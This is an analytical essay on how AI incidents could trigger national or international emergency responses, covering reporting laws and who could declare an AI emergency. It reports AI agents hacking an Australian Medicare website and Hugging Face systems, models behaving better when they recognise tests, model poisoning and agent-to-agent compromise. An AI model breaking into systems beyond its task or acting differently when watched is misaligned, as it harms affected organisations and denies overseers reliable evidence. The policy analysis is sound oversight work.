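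| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user's violent conversations before a school shooting in Canada | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign that used AI-generated articles and media | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from; ten chatbots repeated its claims 33% of the time | Escalate |

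The framework worked best for a single serious event in which AI clearly played a part, such as the espionage campaign, and less well for harm that builds up over many small events. The severity scale is based on measures such as deaths and financial losses, and has no good way to rate distress, dependence or humiliation. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any one category, and the scale made no allowance for some of the victims being children. The paper is inconsistent about the deepfakes, since it also says they passed the severity test when assessed as a group. Both incidents could still escalate because the harm crossed borders.

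Psychological harm from chatbots also has no clear beginning or end. If any amount of it is enough to escalate, the alert will never end, and people will learn to ignore it. Gomez and colleagues would instead set a normal level and respond to sudden rises above it, as financial regulators do with fraud. That seems right, but someone has to decide how much harm is normal, and each developer in effect now decides for itself.

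The framework can also miss cases that look minor only because luck or a quick response prevented the harm. Security researchers got into the Moltbook database in under three minutes, but they reported the flaw and the company fixed it within hours. The severity rating was based on what had happened, so the potential harm counted only under criterion 8, which leads to an alert at most.

According to the description of criterion 2, the framework excludes no domains, yet the Israeli incident was discarded in the test because it was military. Gomez and colleagues estimated its severity at level 5, the highest of the ten incidents. Applying the criterion as written would have led to escalation. They suggest that a future version might refer such cases to another body.

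The test shows that people can apply the framework to real events, and it shows where they struggle. But nobody independently judged which of the ten incidents deserved an international response, so the test can't show how often the framework gives the right answer. Edelstein and colleagues compared Annex 2 assessments with independent judgments. A similar study of AI incidents would be more convincing than another ten examples.

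### Who has to report, and how soon?

A state can often discover an outbreak in its own hospitals, but the first signs of many AI incidents appear only in a developer's logs. Gomez and Machado add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that investigators need information from several developers to see patterns. Even that information would not always be enough. Intelligence agencies and journalists discovered the Russian influence campaign, which left no sign in any developer's systems.

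Lawmakers have begun to require AI developers to report serious incidents. The EU AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027.

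| Rules | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| SB 53, as signed | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act, as signed | 72 hours |
| IHR, for comparison | 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 to notify the WHO |

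The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. It was due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

What the laws count as an incident matters more than the deadlines. SB 53 covers the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer must report that even if nobody is hurt.

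The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader, but parts of it are hard to apply quickly. For example, an engineer looking at logs can't easily tell whether someone has breached a legal obligation that protects fundamental rights, which the definition includes. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable signs beforehand. The four questions in Annex 2 are meant to provide such signs for disease.

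These deadlines also start only when the developer becomes aware of an incident. They don't make the developer look for one, as the Medicare breach in Australia shows.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get private data from a national health institute. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

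| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare website |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after reviewing billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the website has a vulnerability |
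| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials have all heard about it |

OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

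The three PHEIC criteria were written for disease, but officials could adapt them by asking whether a dangerous behaviour, rather than an infection, might spread to other states. The breach of an Australian government website was arguably extraordinary. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes it as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. It also posed some risk to other states, because an agent that breaks into one government's website while doing research might break into another's. It potentially required a coordinated response, since Australia needed evidence from an American company and other governments had reason to check their own systems.

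All three answers could therefore be yes, although the known damage was small. But declaring an international emergency in September over a breach that had ended in June would have been foolish. A committee could avoid this by deciding that a minor breach isn't extraordinary, even if it is new. But the judgment of severity would then depend entirely on the word "extraordinary", which is undefined and has already caused the WHO trouble. The criteria for an AI emergency need an explicit condition about how bad the harm could become.

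The 2026 framework gives a more useful result.

| Criterion | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI as a cause | Yes | OpenAI confirmed it |
| 2. In scope | Yes | The website was civilian |
| 3. Immediate trigger | Probably not | There was no weapon or theft of weights, and no known sign that OpenAI could not have stopped the agent |
| 4. Broader pattern | Possibly | The company's models had also accessed other Australian government websites |
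| 5. Severe harm | No | The agent is not known to have reached personal data |
| 6. Spread across borders | Probably not | The known harm was in Australia and had stopped |
| 7. Irreversible harm to other countries | No | None is known |
| 8. Near miss | Probably | A similar agent could find patient records or a more important system |

The likely result is an alert, which seems right. Other governments could have searched their logs for similar intrusions, and other developers could have checked their agents, without anyone declaring an emergency.

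The answers to criteria 3 and 4 are open to dispute. OpenAI may have been able to stop the agent, but that was of little use while nobody knew what it was doing. If "confirmed ability to intervene" includes noticing the problem, criterion 3 would have required immediate escalation. Criterion 4 could also lead to escalation. OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing its records after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If investigators treated the two incidents as a cluster and found harm in a second country, criterion 6 would turn the alert into an escalation, however minor the harm.

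No framework could have produced an alert in June, because nobody knew about the breach, but one could have come in August. If the deadlines in the table had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under New York's 72-hour rule, 17 August under the EU's five-day rule, or 27 August under California's 15-day rule. California's law probably would not have covered the breach, though, because nobody was hurt.

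According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based largely on press reports, OpenAI said that it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". Wanting to be accurate is a fair reason to leave details out of a first report, but not to delay the report by a month. The IHR deal with this by requiring governments to notify the WHO early and send more information later.

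The Australian government was slow too. The email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and took nine days to reach everyone who needed to know. Australia now plans to make companies report AI breaches, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). That requirement will work better if staff can read the reports at any hour. Truby wants every country to name a 24-hour contact point for AI emergencies, like the national focal points under the IHR.

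### Where the comparison with disease fails

Ebola has agreed definitions of suspected and confirmed cases and a blood test for the virus, but AI incidents have neither. Investigators may not know which version of a model was involved, or whether the harm would have happened without the model. They still disagree about what caused the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs helped to wipe nearly $1 trillion off the value of shares within 15 minutes.

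Public records of AI incidents are a poor substitute for the kind of surveillance used to track disease. They depend heavily on news reports, mostly in English. At the time of one review, only 214 of more than 750 entries in the AI Incident Database had received a standard classification of harm. Reports of AI discrimination fell in 2025, but Gomez and colleagues found no evidence that discrimination itself had declined. A rise or fall in recorded incidents may therefore reflect changes in what journalists choose to cover.

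The WHO depends on governments to report outbreaks. Those governments may lose trade by reporting, but they usually did not cause the outbreak. An AI developer may have to report its own mistake, and may face lawsuits or new regulation as a result. It also owns the model and the logs. Doctors abroad can examine a sick traveller, as they did in Kampala in 2026, but outsiders may have no independent way to study an unreleased AI model.

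Evidence about AI can be better than evidence about disease outbreaks in one respect, because developers can search old runs. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching billions of them, while no health ministry can replay an outbreak to see who infected whom. Whether this helps the public depends on who can demand a search and see the results.

Unlike a virus, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may be safer, or they may only behave better when they recognise a test. Officials should therefore accept a network break-in during a test as proof that a model can do it, but should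 not accept good behaviour in a test as proof that a model will behave well elsewhere.

Finally, AI can cause harm much faster than most diseases. An outbreak that triples every week grows by about 60% in three days, so a 72-hour deadline is tolerable. A hypothetical AI attack that doubled every hour would grow a thousandfold in ten hours. Gomez and colleagues cite research in which a single malicious image, passed from one AI agent to another, could compromise up to a million connected agents. They also note that the OECD's automated system takes one to four days to process news of an incident.

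An AI agent could do harm faster than any committee could assess the evidence. Stock exchanges have the same problem, so they halt trading automatically when prices move beyond a set limit. An AI developer or a power company could similarly decide in advance which signs would make it cut off an agent's access automatically. Officials could then judge afterwards whether there is an emergency. Such a rule will sometimes stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong, but restarting one agent is far easier than withdrawing an international declaration.

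## Who can declare an AI emergency today, and who should be able to?

No international body can declare an AI emergency, and no national government seems to have a power designed for the purpose. Several governments could use their general emergency laws, and the European Commission can restrict a dangerous model without declaring an emergency. A named minister should probably decide whether to declare one, and a public AI institute should probably have a legal right to developers' evidence and the freedom to raise the alarm without the minister's permission.

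| Place | Who can act | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | A scientific panel and the European Commission | The panel can alert the Commission, which can evaluate, restrict or withdraw a model | May not cover models that a developer is still testing |
| China | Central and local governments | Respond under emergency plans with four levels of severity | The AI guidelines are not binding |
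| United States | The president | Declare a national emergency, which unlocks powers in other laws | The main economic power requires a foreign threat |
| United Kingdom | Ministers | Make emergency regulations that last up to 30 days | Little reach over developers abroad |
| United Nations | The Security Council | Find that a situation threatens international peace, and give states binding orders | The United States and China can each veto a decision |

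### The European Union's qualified alert

The closest equivalent to the WHO's system is in the EU AI Act. A panel of up to 60 independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *Article 90* page, the experts must have reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk to the Union as a whole, or that it is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules for models with "systemic risk". They must also set out the facts and their reasons.

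The EU's scientific panel needs a simple majority to issue an alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). A third of the members (20 of 60) can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse. Members publish their interests and cannot have conflicts of interest involving AI developers.

The European Commission decides what to do about an alert. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information and evaluate models itself. According to its *Article 93* page, if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission may ask the developer to reduce it. It may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and can fine a developer that refuses. Before asking for any of these measures, it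 may hold talks with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers binding.

As with a PHEIC, the experts advise but don't make the decision. But the EU's experts can start the process themselves, whereas a WHO Emergency Committee has to wait for the Director-General to convene it. The Act also requires less evidence for an alert than for an order to reduce a risk, much as the IHR set a lower threshold for notification than for declaration. The main weakness is that the alert goes to a regulator and Article 90 does not require anyone to publish it, so a hospital that uses the model might not hear about it.

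Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission meant to rely on the panel's alerts for a year, until its own full investigative powers began in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's experts until 1 June 2026, so nobody could have sent an alert for the first ten months of that period.

The first real test came when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had hacked outside organisations. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October and suggested questions for the two companies. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, does not mention a qualified alert. An alert might have added little by then, since the Commission was already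 investigating.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Some argue that the Act's research exemption covers models under test, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, considers the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Even if she is right about the law, the power to withdraw a model from the market is of little use against one its developer has never sold, such as the internal agent that broke into Australia's Medicare website.

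### National emergency powers

China already plans for AI emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the risks to monitor and prevent. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and describe what a company should do before, during and after each one, but they are only guidance. The paper also notes that China's AI rules so far mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security rather than catastrophes.

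The Chinese government can also act quickly without declaring an emergency. In early 2026 the AI agent OpenClaw spread through technology companies and local governments. China's computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete emails and other important data, and central regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises. A government with that much control over its institutions has less need to declare an emergency at home. But such an administrative order is not addressed to other countries, which may be using the same agent.

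In the United States, the president can declare a national emergency under a 1976 law that does not define the term. The declaration does little by itself, but it lets the president use powers in other laws. The best known of these laws allows the president to block transactions and freeze property, but only in response to a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. It would therefore be easier to use against a Chinese model than an American one, although most of the leading developers are American. California and New York have passed laws on reporting AI incidents, but these do not give anyone the power to declare an AI emergency.

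Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. Such damage includes disruption to health services, energy, communications or the supply of money, so an AI attack on hospitals or banks could qualify. The event must have happened already or be about to happen. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones.

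In September 2026 members of Britain's House of Lords called for emergency powers specifically for AI, such as a "kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems, as Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea within days, arguing that blocking a model inside Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere or others developed it abroad, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report.

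This is a good argument when the danger is an attack from another country. It is weaker when the danger is a faulty model that British hospitals and banks are using, because cutting off their access would protect them wherever the servers are.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists "Power to stop" among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, along with a legal right of access to models and mandatory incident reporting. The government has been keener on access. In October it proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The government would struggle to enforce this against a company with no staff or customers in Britain.

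### The United Nations and the Manchester Compact

The UN Security Council has the strongest international power that could apply to AI. It can find that a situation threatens international peace, as it did with Ebola in 2014, and it can then order states to act. In September 2026 the heads of AI companies addressed the Council on the risk of losing control of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, urged it to support licences for the most advanced systems (Stanciuc 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). But the United States and China can each veto a decision, and their companies build most of the leading models.

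In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an "Emergency Platform" for crises that hit many countries and many parts of society at once. Member states would have given the Secretary-General standing authority to activate it. It would have been a set of procedures, not a new organisation, for bringing together governments, UN agencies, companies and others for a limited time. His examples included pandemics, large-scale disruption in cyberspace and events that nobody had foreseen, so an AI emergency could have qualified.

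Governments did not grant that authority. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, they kept the idea of a "complex global shock", affirmed the Secretary-General's role in bringing governments together during a crisis, and asked him to consider how the UN could respond better within its existing powers. A Secretary-General can therefore call a meeting about an AI crisis, but governments have not agreed on what should trigger the meeting or what they would do afterwards.

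The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. Its findings may influence governments, but it has no formal alert to issue. Its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), examines the breach of Hugging Face's systems by agents that OpenAI was testing. The brief describes three conditions for a loss of control: a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel found that all three were present in this case, and that a local failure could spread across national borders. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

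The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November 2026, which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree during Britain's presidency next year. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four principles:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
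- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The Compact would not give anyone the power to declare an emergency. But its second and third principles would give whoever had that power evidence that governments now often lack. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes agreement more valuable but harder to reach.

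Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, with the support of 20 other countries and the EU, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) calls for an international AI agency that would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments share information about serious risks. It does not propose that the agency declare emergencies, though an agency with that information would be a natural choice to hold that power later.

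### Chatham House's case for preparing in advance

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the think tank Chatham House, argues that a binding international agreement on AI is close to impossible at present. The United States has little reason to limit its own industry by treaty, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models and training methods. A crisis might briefly change both governments' minds, so the paper recommends having plans ready for one.

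Chatham House concludes from three earlier crises that a crisis tends to strengthen existing institutions and seldom creates new ones. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries could act quickly because they already had the necessary powers and expertise. In May 2017, a malicious program called WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the national response. During COVID-19, by contrast, governments largely improvised, and disputes over the origin of the virus and the role of experts made cooperation harder.

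WannaCry is probably the closest of the three to an AI emergency, and it only partly supports this conclusion. Some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. By that evening an independent researcher had bought a web address, which stopped the program from spreading. Three cases are also too few to show that preparation, rather than the nature of each crisis, made the difference.

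The recommendations are still sensible. Chatham House wants governments to draft agreements before they are needed. Governments did this with an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, which was drafted years before they adopted it in 2016. Chatham House also wants AI safety institutes to have a formal role in crises and the money to perform it. Each government would have emergency powers that take effect automatically when preset conditions are met. These would let it demand data quickly, temporarily restrict AI systems and contact other governments through prepared channels, subject to court oversight and transparency rules.

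Setting triggers in advance saves time and makes it harder for a company or a nervous minister to argue that their case is an exception. But automatic consequences can be out of proportion to the danger, as governments feared in 2009. So a trigger should automatically start only measures that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as an order to preserve logs and share them with investigators. A person should decide whether to shut down a system that hospitals depend on.

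### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Access to evidence | Speed | Independence from those who would bear the cost | Legitimacy | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best, since it has the model and the logs | Minutes or hours, once it notices | Poor | Weak | Can stop models on its own servers |
| National government | Depends on developers and intelligence agencies | Hours or days | Mixed, as it may want to protect its industry | Strong at home | Strong within its borders |
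| AI safety or security institute | Good where developers cooperate | Probably days | Fairly good, but the government funds it | Technical | Can advise and warn |
| Scientific panel | Mostly what others provide | Weeks or months | Good | Technical, from many countries | Can advise and warn |
| International official | Depends on governments | Days or weeks | Open to pressure from powerful states | Broad, if most states take part | Can advise and bring states together |

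A model's developer will usually be the first able to stop it, and developers have sometimes acted on incomplete evidence. Zhang and colleagues recount that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a capability threshold. But a developer loses money and customers by stopping, and its rivals may carry on. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing this collective action problem. The law should therefore require developers to stop a dangerous model and report it, but should not leave them to decide whether the public faces an emergency.

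A national government has the best combination of legitimacy and power. But the government with power over the developer may not govern the people in danger. An American president can put more pressure on the leading developers than anyone else, but according to Uuk, Donald Trump has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence a "hoax". A government in a smaller country might want to act but have no way to reach the model.

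An AI institute would judge the evidence better than most ministers. Chatham House favours giving institutes a larger role because they already test models and have agreements with leading developers. But Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right to see a model, so a developer could refuse access when it matters most. The institute is also part of the government. It published a letter on the growing risks of AI on 30 November because Burnham asked it to, and another prime minister might prefer to keep such a letter private. A legal duty to publish serious warnings would prevent that.

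Scientific panels are more independent but slower. The UN panel's brief came out about two months after the Hugging Face breach, and the EU panel held its special meeting in October. That is fast enough to decide whether a series of incidents has a common cause, but far too slow for an attack in progress.

An international official could warn every country at once, including the many that have no AI institute. But the official would have less information than the WHO's Director-General, because no worldwide treaty requires governments to report AI incidents the way the IHR require them to report outbreaks. Until one does, the official would be most useful for passing on warnings from national institutes.

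No candidate does well on every count, so the work should be divided among them. Suppose an AI agent that orders supplies for pharmacies in 12 countries starts cancelling insulin deliveries. The developer notices by mid-morning, cuts the agent off and informs the institute. The institute finds that two other companies' products use the same model, and publishes an alert that afternoon. A minister in each country then decides whether to declare an emergency. A minister whose pharmacies have a month's supply doesn't need to, but one whose pharmacies will run out in three days may need powers to move stock between them. All 12 ministers rely on the same evidence, but each answers to their own parliament.

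### Objections to emergency powers over AI

Emergency powers often outlast the emergency. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. An expiry date is therefore a weak safeguard if the person who holds the powers can also extend them.

A better safeguard is to require a separate body to vote on each extension, and to make later extensions harder to pass. In South Africa, a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority, and every later one needs 60% of the members. A government that declares an AI emergency should also have to publish its reasons at once and submit to an independent review afterwards. Officials who expect a review have a reason to keep records and use their powers carefully, although the review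 cannot undo the damage from a bad decision.

A government might also declare an emergency to seize control of a rival's technology. Investigators could have good reasons to demand a model's weights and logs, but those are also what a competitor would most want. Companies that merely suspect this motive could hide incidents, much as governments have hidden outbreaks to protect trade. Britain's plan to inspect foreign companies could raise this suspicion even if its purpose is honest.

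The law could reduce the danger by limiting what a declaration allows. Officials might be able to halt a model, order the developer to preserve its records, and test the model on the developer's own computers, but not copy it. A court could hear a challenge within days. These safeguards would reassure companies in countries with independent courts, but they would probably not persuade the American or Chinese government to let the other inspect its most advanced models.

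The American and Chinese governments might ignore an outside body. Chesterman and Hall reply that the two should not be allowed to hold up everyone else, and that countries such as Britain, France, India and Japan could begin without them. This approach works better for warnings than for control. Without American or Chinese approval, willing countries could share incident reports and tell their hospitals to disconnect a faulty agent. But they could not easily make an American or Chinese developer switch off a model at its source. Their best way to apply pressure would be to threaten to close their markets, which is more credible from the EU than from a small country acting alone.

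Existing law may be enough. China restricted OpenClaw without an AI emergency law. When a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences, neither of which required an emergency declaration.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was less satisfied with the law. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls the law "patchy and confused" and finds that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates their work. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, but the lack of a coordinator would matter even more in an emergency.

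General emergency laws seem adequate for responding to the effects of an AI failure, for example by moving patients, rationing fuel or restoring a network. They are less useful for discovering the failure early, because the broadest powers usually become available only when serious damage has begun or is close, and until then the developer has most of the evidence. The more urgent reform is to give a public institute a legal right to that evidence in ordinary times and a duty to examine it, which might also mean that governments seldom need to declare an AI emergency.
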